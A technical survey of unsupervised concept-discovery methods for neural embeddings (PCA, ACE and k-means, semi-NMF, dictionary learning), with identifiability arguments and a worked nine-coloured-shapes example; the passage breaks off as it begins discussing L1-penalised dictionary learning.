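# Unsupervised concept discovery in neural embeddings: PCA, semi-NMF, dictionary learning and ACE tested against known concepts

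## Concept directions and what counts as ground truth

Unsupervised concept discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Without using labels, its methods search the internal vectors that a network computes for many inputs for directions that match human concepts such as "red", "small bird" or "true statement". Four methods recur in the literature. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) clusters the vectors of image segments. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) represents each vector as a weighted sum of parts with no negative weights. Dictionary learning represents each vector with a few parts from a large set, and its current form is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained for the purpose. All four return directions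 whatever data they receive, and a few well-chosen example images can make almost any direction look meaningful. A stricter test checks whether a method finds the concepts in data where they are already known. This requires a correct answer to compare against, which is hard to obtain for the inside of a network.

### Embeddings, directions and scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an input, or part of an input, such as a word or an image patch. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, represents each picture as several hundred numbers. Each number may mean nothing on its own, but together they give the picture a position in a space with one dimension per number. In that space, pictures that share a property often differ from the rest in a common direction. A concept vector is a direction taken to represent one concept.

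The idea of concept directions comes from work on word embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the step from "woman" to "man". This pattern was inconsistent. GloVe, a later set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. In 2018, Kim and colleagues brought concept vectors to image classifiers. They collected pictures of a concept and random pictures, trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and used the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. Someone still had to choose the concept and gather the pictures, and ACE was introduced a year later to remove that work.

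*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes several claims of different strength that "linear" can cover. A concept may be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary divides, for example, red objects from the rest. It may be directional, meaning that changing an object from green to red moves the embedding along the same direction whatever the object. Or concepts may be additive, meaning that the embedding of a red sphere is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "sphere". A separable concept need not have a consistent direction. Unsupervised methods rely on additivity because they decompose embeddings into sums. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also formalises the linear hypothesis as additivity, with a hidden state equal to the sum of the vectors of its concepts.

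Real models only partly fit the additive picture. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested three families of vision models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. They kept only the part of each embedding that linear classifiers use to read off the labelled concepts, rescaled it so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the result, and measured how much of it a sum of one vector per concept could explain. The R² was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with a higher R² also classified unseen combinations of concepts more accurately. These results give the additive assumption some support, but a method that relies on it starts with a good part of the data unexplained.

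Researchers usually score an embedding z against a concept vector v by projection or by cosine. The projection, z·v/|v|, measures how far z extends along v. The cosine, z·v/(|z||v|), also divides by the length of z, so it ranges from −1 to 1. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) defines the concept score as the cosine. Both scores depend on the origin, which has no special meaning in an embedding space, so researchers commonly subtract the mean embedding first.

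### Codes times atoms

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the methods are versions of one problem. Stack n embeddings as the rows of a matrix Z. Choose k vectors, the atoms, as the columns of a matrix V. Give each embedding a code, a list of k weights, and stack the codes as the rows of a matrix U. The task is then to choose U and V so that the squared error ‖Z − UVᵀ‖² is as small as possible, which means that each embedding is approximately a weighted sum of atoms:

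z ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

The methods differ in what they forbid.

| Method | Codes (U) | Atoms (V) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, clustering step (k-means) | a single 1 in each row, zeros elsewhere | free |
| PCA | free | orthogonal, of length one |
| Semi-NMF | no negative entries | free |
| Dictionary learning, SAE | few non-zero entries in each row; in an SAE a trained network computes them | free in direction |

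Fel and colleagues list plain NMF, which forbids negative numbers in the atoms too, so it suits only embeddings without negative entries. Semi-NMF removes this restriction. Fel and colleagues also call the whole family "dictionary learning", but from here on the term has the narrower meaning given in the table.

The constraints matter more than the error does. Without them, any invertible k × k matrix M turns one solution into another, since UM and V(M⁻¹)ᵀ have the same product as U and V. An atom for "red" and an atom for "sphere" could give way to two arbitrary mixtures of them, and the reconstruction would be exactly as good. Even a well-chosen constraint leaves some freedom. Nobody can say which atom is number one, and doubling an atom while halving its weights changes nothing. Hence the best that anyone can ask for is the true vectors up to order and scale, and a theorem that promises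 this under stated conditions is an identifiability result. (PCA and k-means settle the scale by convention, though PCA still leaves the sign open: v and −v serve equally well.)

Additive concepts bring a further ambiguity. Concepts are grouped into attributes, each with mutually exclusive values, such as colour with the values red, green and blue. Adding any vector w to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves the sum for each coloured shape unchanged. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that the individual vectors are never unique without further constraints. They therefore split off the overall mean and require the vectors within each attribute to sum to zero. The decomposition is then unique and can be computed from simple averages. The vector for "red" is the mean of the red combinations minus the mean of all combinations.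 It therefore represents red relative to the other colours in the data, and adding yellow objects changes it.

### Three sources of right answers

Most tests take their ground truth from human labels, which might mark each bird photograph as white or black, small or large. Comparing a discovered direction with a label requires a vector for that label. Stein and colleagues used the mean embedding of all samples with the label as a surrogate for the true vector. For rendered images of single objects in three colours and three shapes, this gave fifteen vectors, six for the single concepts and nine for the combinations. After centring, the colour vectors were roughly orthogonal to the shape vectors but not to each other.

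They also proved that this pattern arises with high probability in high dimensions. Their proof assumes that the vectors for the combinations are independent random draws, which contain no colour or shape. Because averages of random vectors also show the pattern, near-orthogonality between attributes is not enough to show that a model composes its concepts by addition. Lee and colleagues report a similar objection to earlier work on language models, where even random concepts were nearly orthogonal.

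A mean can also be a mediocre concept vector. Stein and colleagues measured how well the mean embedding of each group of birds ranked that group above the others. They used the AUC, the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.999 for "white" but only 0.847 for "large". If a method fails to recover the "large" vector, the vector itself may be a poor target. The mean also depends on the mix of samples. For example, if most red objects in a collection are spheres, the red mean shifts towards "sphere". Finally, labels don't cover every concept a method may find. One method in the same study found a direction for birds in people's hands, which the dataset does not label, so this discovery is not counted in a score based on labels.

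Rendered images have more reliable records of their factors, because whoever renders a scene sets them. dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, varies shape, orientation, size, colour, and horizontal and vertical position, and a designer can show every combination equally often. This removes annotators' mistakes and the bias towards "sphere", but it does not reveal the concept vectors, because the factors describe the image and the model alone determines the embedding. Uselis and colleagues had to average over images to recover the vectors, as one does with annotators' labels. They also found that a factor seldom lies along a single direction. Continuous and ordered factors took up to four dimensions, often two or fewer, and discrete factors tended to take more.

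Only artificial embeddings avoid the averaging. An experimenter draws a set of vectors, adds a few of them together for each sample, perhaps with noise, and gives the method only the sums. The experimenter therefore knows every planted vector and every code exactly, but has also decided that concepts are directions, that they add, and how many occur at once. A method whose constraints match those choices will do well, but its success is no evidence that CLIP embeddings have the same structure. Failure is more informative, because if a method cannot find planted vectors under conditions made for it, there is little reason to trust its output on a real model.

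With labels and rendered factors, another risk is that the model does not represent the named concept as a direction at all. In their survey, Lee and colleagues recount an example from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A discovery method that found what the model encodes would have scored poorly against the labels "black" and "white". In other cases a better label may not exist. The survey also lists relations, such as company to chief executive, for which researchers found no linear representation.

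Days of the week are the standard counterexample to the idea that each concept has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that language models place the days around a circle, and interpreted the circle as reflecting a continuous notion of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that continuity. They moved the embedding of a weekday around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Clock times in the prompt ("It was {time} on {day}") shifted the embedding by at most 6.3 degrees along the circle, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. On this evidence, "Wednesday" has its own direction, but the attribute "day of the week" occupies a plane. A method that returned two perpendicular axes of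 that plane would find the attribute, but would match the direction of any particular day only by chance.

### Nine coloured shapes

A small artificial example has the same geometry with fewer values. It borrows the three colours and three shapes of Stein and colleagues' rendered objects and idealises the rest, and all numbers attached to it follow from the set-up by arithmetic, not from measurements on a model. Each embedding is a colour vector of length a plus a shape vector of length b. The three colours lie 120 degrees apart in one plane, and the three shapes lie 120 degrees apart in a second plane orthogonal to the first. All nine combinations are equally common. In coordinates, the six vectors are:

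| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| red | a · (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| green | a · (−½, √3/2, 0, 0) |
| blue | a · (−½, −√3/2, 0, 0) |
| sphere | b · (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| cube | b · (0, 0, −½, √3/2) |
| cylinder | b · (0, 0, −½, −√3/2) |

The 120-degree angle follows from Trager and colleagues' condition that the vectors of each attribute sum to zero, which three vectors of equal length can do only if they are 120 degrees apart. The triangle has some support in real models. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes simple categorical concepts as simplices, and a simplex with three corners is a triangle. The exact right angle between the planes is more of an idealization. Uselis and colleagues measured average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 between vectors of different attributes, where the example has zero.

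If a = 1 and b = 2, the model encodes shape more strongly than colour, and a red sphere is the vector (1, 0, 2, 0), of length √5. Its projection on "red" is 1, and its cosine with "red" is 1/√5, or 0.45. Its cosine is −0.22 with "green" and 0.89 with "sphere". Every red object has a cosine of 0.45 with "red" and every other object has −0.22, so the concept vector perfectly separates red objects from the rest even though no object's cosine with it is close to 1.

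The nine embeddings have a mean of zero, and the three red ones average to the red vector because the sphere, cube and cylinder vectors cancel. Labels, rendering factors and planted vectors therefore all give the same ground truth here, which almost never happens with real data. A method passes if it returns the six vectors in the table, in any order and at any positive length. It fails if it returns composite directions, such as one for "red sphere", or the four perpendicular axes of the two planes. Either the nine composites or the four axes would still reconstruct the data without error.

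## PCA and ACE: directions of greatest variance and centres of clusters

Concept discovery with PCA relies on a concept making embeddings vary strongly along one direction, while ACE relies on it making certain embeddings lie close together, so that their average can represent the concept. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they fail in different ways on the nine coloured shapes.

### How PCA chooses its directions

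Researchers often try PCA first on a new set of embeddings because it is fast and has an exact solution. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses PCA as a baseline and describes it as a test of whether embeddings vary most along the directions of single concepts.

PCA first subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding, so that the variance along a direction is the average squared projection on it. If Z holds the n centred embeddings as rows, their covariance matrix is C = ZᵀZ/n, and the variance along a vector v of length one is vᵀCv. The first principal component is the v that solves

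maximise vᵀCv subject to |v| = 1.

At the maximum, Cv = λv for some number λ, so v is an eigenvector of C, a vector that C rescales without turning. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀCv = λ. The eigenvalue λ is therefore the variance along v, and the first component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component maximises the variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier components. These are the other eigenvectors, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. No set of k atoms reconstructs the centred embeddings with a smaller squared error than the first k components.

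Because PCA measures only variance, it cannot find a concept that every sample shares. Fel and colleagues give the example of a set of dog photographs that all show a dog's head. The head adds the same vector to each embedding, and centring removes it. PCA also gives little weight to rare concepts. If a concept vector of length a is present in a share p of the samples, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)a² along its own direction. This is largest when half of the samples have the concept. A concept found in 1% of samples needs a vector about five times as long to contribute as much variance as one found in half of them.

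The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which is a problem when the component is used as a concept vector, because a vector that represents "red" no longer does so when its sign is flipped. Some researchers use both directions. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which analyses the embeddings of social media posts, notes that one principal component can often represent two distinct concepts, one in its positive direction and one in its negative.

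### When the principal components are the true concepts

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, set out the conditions under which PCA must find the right answer. They suppose that K scores describe each image, such as the wingspan and beak length of a bird, and that the embedding is z = Ds, where s is the list of scores and the columns of D are the true concept vectors. Their theorem has three conditions:

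- The scores are uncorrelated across the images.
- Their variances are all different, and none is zero.
- The concept vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one.

PCA then returns the true concept vectors up to order and sign. Let M be the matrix whose rows are the principal components, so that PCA gives an image the scores Mz = MDs. The matrix Q = MD is orthogonal because M and D are. If Λ is the covariance matrix of the true scores, PCA's scores have covariance QΛQᵀ. Both matrices are diagonal because the true scores are uncorrelated and so are PCA's. This is possible only if every row of Q is an eigenvector of Λ. When the diagonal entries of Λ all differ, its only eigenvectors are multiples of the coordinate axes. Each row of Q therefore contains a single 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, so each principal component is one true concept vector, possibly reversed.

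Each condition is necessary. If two concepts have perpendicular vectors and variances of 4 and 1, but their scores have a correlation of 0.5, PCA's axes lie 17 degrees away from the true ones. If the variances are equal, any correlation, however weak, puts the axes at 45 degrees to the concept vectors. Correlations are common in photographs. Leemann and colleagues mention that most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have a dark background, which led a classifier to mistake a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern.

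If the scores are uncorrelated but have equal variances, every direction in the plane of the two concepts is an eigenvector, so PCA has no basis for choosing one perpendicular pair of axes over another. Sometimes no method could identify the true axes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concept extraction as the recovery of the process that generated the embeddings. In one of their examples, the scores are independent and normally distributed with variance one, and the embedding is z = Gs. The embeddings then follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance GGᵀ. For any rotation R, replacing G with GR gives the same GGᵀ, so the embeddings contain no information about which axes are the true ones. If the scores are not normally distributed, the embeddings contain more information about the axes, which PCA does not use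 but independent component analysis, a related method, can.

Variances are rarely exactly equal in practice, but nearly equal variances are enough to make the axes depend on the sample. Fel and colleagues measured this kind of instability by extracting concepts several times from different subsets of the images of one class, matching the resulting sets, and comparing the vectors by cosine. PCA scored 0.38 to 0.43 on three image classifiers and k-means scored 0.04 to 0.08, where lower means more consistent. PCA still had the smallest reconstruction error in that comparison. Nearly equal variances are a likely cause of PCA's instability, since changing a few images can rotate the axes within a plane without affecting how well the plane fits.

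The third condition is that the concept vectors are perpendicular. If two uncorrelated concepts of equal variance have vectors 60 degrees apart, PCA returns the sum and the difference of those vectors. The sum lies 30 degrees from each concept vector, and the difference is a contrast between the two concepts. Leemann and colleagues consider perpendicular concept vectors "rather unlikely in practice". This may be too pessimistic for concepts from different attributes, since Uselis and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.1 between them. The condition does fail outright for concepts from the same attribute.

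Mutually exclusive values break all three conditions. A red object is not green, so with three equally common colours, the presence of red and the presence of green have a correlation of −½. The three colours also have the same variance, and their vectors are 120 degrees apart. The theorem suits quantities that vary along one scale, such as wingspan, much better than lists of alternatives.

### PCA on the nine coloured shapes

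In the artificial example, the projections of the three colours onto a direction in the colour plane at an angle θ from "red" are a cos θ, a cos(θ − 120°) and a cos(θ − 240°). The average of their squares is a²/2 for every θ. The variance in the shape plane is likewise b²/2 in every direction. With a = 1 and b = 2, the covariance matrix is diagonal with the entries ½, ½, 2 and 2. The first two principal components therefore span the shape plane and the last two span the colour plane, so no component mixes colour with shape. But the position of the axes within each plane is arbitrary, because the variance there is the same in every direction.

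How close can two perpendicular axes come to three colours? Suppose first that signs count, so that a component pointing away from a colour does not represent it. Put red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. The best position for the axes is between two colours, for example at 15 and 105 degrees. Each axis is then 15 degrees from a colour, with a cosine of 0.966. Blue is 135 degrees from both axes, so its cosine with them is negative, and its best match is one of the shape axes, with a cosine of zero. The mean over the three colours is

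(cos 15° + cos 15° + 0)/3 = 0.644.

Turning the axes by a further x degrees changes the two large cosines to cos(15° + x) and cos(15° − x). Their sum is 2 cos 15° cos x, which is largest when x is zero. Larger turns eventually bring blue within 90 degrees of an axis, but the cosines for the other colours fall by more than blue's rises. The mean is 0.408 at the worst angle.

If signs do not count, each axis can represent a colour at either end. The best position then has one axis exactly along a colour, such as red. Green and blue lie 30 degrees from opposite ends of the other axis, with a cosine of 0.866 each in absolute value, and the mean is

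(1 + cos 30° + cos 30°)/3 = 0.911.

The mean now hardly depends on the position of the axes and never falls below 0.880. The axis between green and blue is a single atom that represents two concepts, much like the two-ended components in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*.

Much of the difference between 0.644 and 0.911 is thus due to how signs are treated. If red objects are slightly more common than the others, the variances in the colour plane are no longer equal, and PCA puts one axis exactly along red. Nothing in the data determines whether that axis points towards red or away from it. With signs counted and the other axis pointing towards green, the mean cosine is 0.622 if the first axis points towards red and 0.455 if it points away.

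All of this requires a and b to be unequal. If they are equal, the variance is the same in all four dimensions, and PCA may return axes that combine colours with shapes. The colours could then score higher by luck. Three perpendicular axes tilted out of the colour plane, like the edges at the corner of a cube seen from above that corner, can each have a cosine of 0.816 with a different colour, compared with 0.644 before. But these axes no longer represent colour alone.

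### ACE from image segments to ranked concepts

ACE began as a way to find which visual concepts a trained image classifier relies on when it recognises a class. It treats each class separately. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied ACE to a network called Inception-V3, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

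For each class, they took 50 images and used SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels, to divide each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gave 145 segments per image, or 7,250 per class. The three resolutions were meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. They resized each segment to the network's input size, padded it with grey, and recorded its embedding at a late layer. They chose this layer as a compromise, because earlier layers grouped colours and textures better and later ones grouped objects better.

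They then clustered the embeddings using k-means with 25 clusters. They kept only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster, to remove outliers, and discarded clusters that were too small or came from too few images. For example, a patch of grass in one photograph of a police van can produce many similar segments that form their own cluster, although grass has little to do with police vans. They kept a cluster if its segments came from more than half of the images, if its segments came from a quarter of the images and outnumbered the images, or if it had more than twice as many segments as there were images.

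Finally, they ranked the finished clusters by TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), an importance score that Kim and colleagues had introduced with their concept vectors. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which moving the embedding slightly in the concept's direction raises the network's score for that class. A TCAV score of 0.9 for stripes and the class "zebra" would mean that a small move towards stripes raises the "zebra" score for 90% of the zebra images.

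Two experiments with 30 participants tested whether people could make sense of ACE's clusters. In one, participants saw six images and picked out the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time when the images came from ACE's clusters and 97% when they came from concepts labelled by hand. In the other, they saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful in 95.6% of cases. They also described their choice in one word, and on average 56% used the most frequent word or a synonym.

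These results were good for 2019, but they measure coherence, which is a weaker property than recovery. A cluster of red spheres would easily pass both tests. Participants would easily spot a blue cube among the spheres, and if most of them wrote "ball", agreement would be high and nobody would notice that the cluster also depends on colour. The outliers had also been removed before participants judged the clusters.

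Ghorbani and colleagues checked the importance ranking separately, by removing concepts from images and adding them back. Removing the five highest-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Some of the rankings were unexpected. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and the researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. Such a finding is useful for debugging a classifier whether or not the cluster corresponds to a single concept.

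They acknowledged the method's weaknesses. ACE sometimes returned duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, and they could not say whether the network distinguished them. ACE also finds only concepts that occupy a group of pixels, which excludes more abstract ones. Resizing the segments can cause problems too, because the same wheel can fill a small segment in one picture and a large one in another. ACE therefore works best with a network that is robust to changes of scale, which Leemann and colleagues list as a restriction on its use. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) also criticise the segments. They say that ACE often introduces artefacts into its concepts, which may not match the way the model makes its decisions.

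### What remains when "ACE" means k-means

Many comparisons keep only the clustering step. Stein and colleagues list their baseline as "ACE (KMeans)" and apply it to the embeddings of whole samples. k-means divides the embeddings into k clusters and chooses the clusters and their centres so as to minimise

Σᵢ |zᵢ − μ(i)|²,

where μ(i) is the centre of the cluster that contains embedding zᵢ. The usual algorithm starts from k provisional centres and alternates between two steps. It assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the mean of its embeddings, until nothing changes. The result can depend on the starting positions, so researchers often run it several times and keep the solution with the smallest error. The final centres serve as concept vectors.

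The most important loss is the segmentation. ACE assigns each segment to one cluster, but an image has 145 segments, so one image can contribute to many concepts. A small segment from the middle of a red sphere shows red and little of the outline, so it may well be clustered with similar segments from red cubes. One of the clusters that Ghorbani and colleagues found was simply the colour blue. When whole-image embeddings are clustered instead, each image belongs to exactly one cluster and cannot contribute to several concepts. Fel and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation, since a code with a single non-zero entry cannot express a combination of concepts.

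The simplified version also omits ACE's outlier removal, its filters for rare clusters and its ranking by TCAV. The filters matter for a comparison with labels because they would have discarded some bad clusters before scoring. But the simplified version also avoids the artefacts that resizing and grey padding can cause, since whole images need neither. A score for k-means on whole embeddings, good or poor, is therefore only weak evidence about ACE as published.

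Some researchers cluster smaller units without segmenting images. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) applies k-means to the embeddings of individual tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input. It uses 1,000 clusters for tokens and 50 for the embeddings of whole inputs, which it clusters separately. An input with many tokens can belong to many clusters, as in ACE, but each token is assigned to only one, even if its embedding combines several concepts.

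### k-means on the nine coloured shapes

In the artificial example, with a = 1 and b = 2, nine clusters reconstruct the data perfectly. Each centre coincides with one of the nine embeddings, so k-means returns combinations such as "red sphere" and "green cube" rather than any of the six concepts. The centre for "red sphere" has a cosine of only 0.45 with the vector for "red", though it can look better on a ranking-based score such as the AUC.

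Asking for three clusters gives a very different result. If k-means groups the objects by shape, each centre is the exact vector of a shape, because the three colours cancel. Every object then lies at a distance a from its centre, and the total squared error is 9a², or 9. Grouping by colour leaves an error of 9b², or 36. No other grouping into three clusters has a smaller error than the better of these two, so k-means returns the three shapes perfectly and no colours. If the colour vectors were longer than the shape vectors, it would return the three colours instead.

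With six clusters, the same as the number of concepts, the best solutions keep the shapes apart and use the three extra clusters to split shapes by colour. One solution has a centre for red spheres and another for green and blue spheres together, with similar splits for cubes and cylinders. Another splits the spheres into three clusters and the cubes into two, and leaves the cylinders whole. There are 45 best solutions, each with an error of 4.5.

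| Number of clusters | Best grouping | Squared error | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | by shape | 9 | three shapes, no colours |
| 6 | by shape, partly split by colour | 4.5 | one shape at most |
| 9 | one cluster per combination | 0 | none |

The error falls as the number of recovered concepts falls, so a lower error does not indicate a better number of clusters. A common rule is to plot the error against the number of clusters and stop at the "elbow", where the curve flattens. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* chose its cluster numbers this way. In the example, the error is 45 with one cluster, 27 with two and 9 with three, and then falls by only 1.5 with each further cluster. The elbow is clearly at three, which is the best choice here, but three clusters still recover none of the colours.

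Consistent results don't show that the clusters are correct either. With nine clusters, the best solution is the same wrong one for any sample that contains all nine combinations. The low scores that k-means achieved in Fel and colleagues' stability test therefore show that its centres are reproducible, but those centres could still be composites.

The failure comes from the assumption that each input belongs to one cluster. A red sphere can be grouped with red objects, with spheres, or with other red spheres, but k-means cannot count it as both red and a sphere. PCA can describe a red sphere as the sum of a colour part and a shape part, but its axes must be perpendicular even within an attribute, where the true vectors are not. Stein and colleagues likewise note that PCA enforces right angles between attributes and rules out other angles within them, while ACE does neither.

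In the example, the two methods can complement each other. Projecting the nine embeddings onto the last two principal components leaves only their colours, and k-means with three clusters then recovers red, green and blue exactly. This works because the colour and shape planes have clearly different variances, and because we already know that each attribute occupies two dimensions. In an embedding with several hundred dimensions and an unknown number of attributes, we would first have to find the planes.

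## Semi-NMF and dictionary learning: non-negative codes and sparse codes

Semi-NMF and dictionary learning can represent an embedding with several atoms, whereas k-means uses only one. Unlike PCA's components, their atoms don't have to be orthogonal. Whether they find the concepts therefore depends on how they constrain the codes. Semi-NMF doesn't allow negative weights, and dictionary learning keeps the number of non-zero weights small.

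### Semi-NMF as a looser k-means

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, arrived at semi-NMF by loosening k-means. If the single 1 in each k-means code gives way to weights of any size from zero upwards, the reconstruction generally improves, and an embedding can belong to several clusters to different degrees. With embeddings Z, codes U and atoms V as before, the problem is to

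minimise ‖Z − UVᵀ‖² subject to U ≥ 0.

Their algorithm starts from a k-means clustering, adds 0.2 to every weight, and then alternates between two updates. With the codes held fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best atoms:

V = ZᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹.

With the atoms held fixed, the algorithm multiplies each weight by a correction factor:

uᵢⱼ ← uᵢⱼ · √( [(ZV)⁺ + U(VᵀV)⁻]ᵢⱼ / [(ZV)⁻ + U(VᵀV)⁺]ᵢⱼ ).

Here A⁺ keeps the positive entries of a matrix A and sets the rest to zero, and A⁻ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero. The factor is greater than 1 exactly when a larger weight would reduce the error. It is never negative, so the weights cannot become negative. Ding and colleagues proved that neither update raises the error, and they reported that the method usually takes about 100 rounds.

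Multiplication cannot change a weight of zero, so without the added 0.2 the algorithm could never leave the k-means clustering it started from. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, point out that a weight can also become stuck at zero later, and that the algorithm may settle at a point that is not a local optimum even though the error never rises. They solve directly for the weights of one atom at a time, which takes about as much computation per round and converges considerably faster.

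Ordinary NMF does not suit centred embeddings because it also forbids negative numbers in the atoms. In the artificial example with a = 1 and b = 2, the green cube is the vector (−½, √3/2, −1, √3). The best approximation NMF could give replaces −½ and −1 with zeros, which loses a quarter of the vector's squared length. Adding a constant to every coordinate would remove the negative numbers, but the result would depend on the coordinate axes, which usually have no meaning of their own.

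The argument for non-negative codes is that they separate an embedding into parts. Fel and colleagues contrast NMF, which builds an embedding only by adding components, with PCA, whose components describe the whole and can cancel each other. When they applied NMF to three image classifiers, roughly 44% to 68% of the weights were zero, and the reconstruction error was only slightly higher than PCA's. NMF scored 0.14 to 0.17 in their stability test, making it more consistent than PCA but less consistent than k-means.

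It is less clear that semi-NMF has these advantages. In NMF, an embedding with a zero in some coordinate cannot use any atom with a positive entry there, because no other atom could cancel that entry. This forces many weights to zero. Semi-NMF atoms have entries of both signs, so two atoms can cancel each other even when their weights are positive. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) apply semi-NMF to language models and hold that it keeps the interpretability of NMF. But they also constrain each atom by setting all but its largest entries to zero.

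### How little non-negative codes determine

Gillis and Kumar proved that requiring non-negative codes adds at most one atom to a factorisation. Given any factorisation with k atoms and weights of either sign, we can add an atom equal to minus the sum of the others. The k + 1 atoms then sum to zero, so adding the same number to all of an embedding's weights doesn't change its reconstruction, and a large enough number makes every weight non-negative. In two dimensions, this means that a large enough triangle can enclose any finite set of points.

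The artificial example has four dimensions, so five atoms are enough, such as the four coordinate axes and the vector (−1, −1, −1, −1). The weights for the green cube would start as (−½, 0.87, −1, 1.73, 0), and adding 1 to each gives (0.5, 1.87, 0, 2.73, 1). The codes are non-negative and the reconstruction is exact, yet no atom represents green, blue, cube or cylinder. The four axes could also point in any other perpendicular directions.

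The extra atom is unnecessary only if all the non-zero embeddings lie strictly on one side of some flat boundary through the origin. Centred embeddings never do, because their projections on any direction sum to zero and so cannot all be positive. For centred data, semi-NMF with 101 atoms therefore reconstructs at least as well as PCA with 100 components. For data without negative entries, the extra atom is usually unnecessary, and a simple transformation of the best unconstrained solution is already optimal. Gillis and Kumar conclude that in these cases "it is not clear what semi-NMF brings to the table". The codes they construct this way are dense, with each atom usually absent from only one embedding.

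These results change the interpretation of an early demonstration by Ding and colleagues. On a small matrix of seven data points, semi-NMF with two atoms had an error of 0.27944, compared with 0.27940 for the best unconstrained factorisation. They saw this as a good result because semi-NMF was more interpretable and almost as accurate. But the error may have increased so little because the constraint excludes very little.

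The colours show what this freedom can do to a concept. Suppose three of semi-NMF's six atoms lie in the colour plane and are as long as the colour vectors, but point 60 degrees away from the true colours. With red at 0 degrees as before, these atoms are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The atoms at 60 and 300 degrees add up to red, since each contributes cos 60° = ½ along the red direction and their sideways parts cancel. Green and blue are likewise each the sum of their two nearest atoms. The error is zero and no weight is negative, but each atom has a cosine of only 0.5 with its two nearest colours.

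Each turned atom points directly away from the third colour. The atom at 60 degrees is the opposite of blue, so it could be called "not blue", and the code for red amounts to "not green and not blue". These atoms match the colours perfectly under a score that ignores signs.

The three atoms can also be turned by any angle x between 0 and 60 degrees. Each colour is then the sum of two neighbouring atoms with weights sin(120° − x)/sin 120° and sin x/sin 120°, both non-negative. The cosine between a colour and its nearest atom is cos x. If every angle were equally likely, this cosine would average 0.83, higher than PCA's best of 0.64 when signs count. But with semi-NMF the angle depends on the starting point, not on the data.

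Fixing the angle requires a criterion that favours the true atoms over the turned ones. One way is to require the weights for the colour atoms to sum to one and choose the smallest triangle of atoms that contains the colours. The turned triangle would have to be twice as large in each direction to contain them, with four times the area, so the method would choose the true triangle. De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert (2020), in *Deep Matrix Factorizations*, report that such minimum-volume versions of NMF have uniqueness guarantees under stated conditions, and mention sparse NMF as another variant that performs well. The other way is to penalise large or numerous weights. In the example, the two weights for a colour add up to 2 cos(60° − x), which rises from 1 at the true colours to 2 at 60 degrees, so a method that keeps this sum small would return the atoms to the true colours.

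### Dictionary learning with an L1 penalty

Dictionary learning assumes that each embedding contains only a few of many possible concepts. Its most direct form would limit the number of non-zero weights to some K, but finding the best code would then mean searching through sets of atoms. With 1,000 atoms and K = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets. The usual substitute adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, which is their L1 norm:

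minimise Σᵢ ( |zᵢ − Vuᵢ|² + λ Σⱼ |uᵢⱼ| ), with every atom of length one.

λ sets the penalty for using an atom. The atoms must have fixed lengths, because doubling every atom and halving every weight would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

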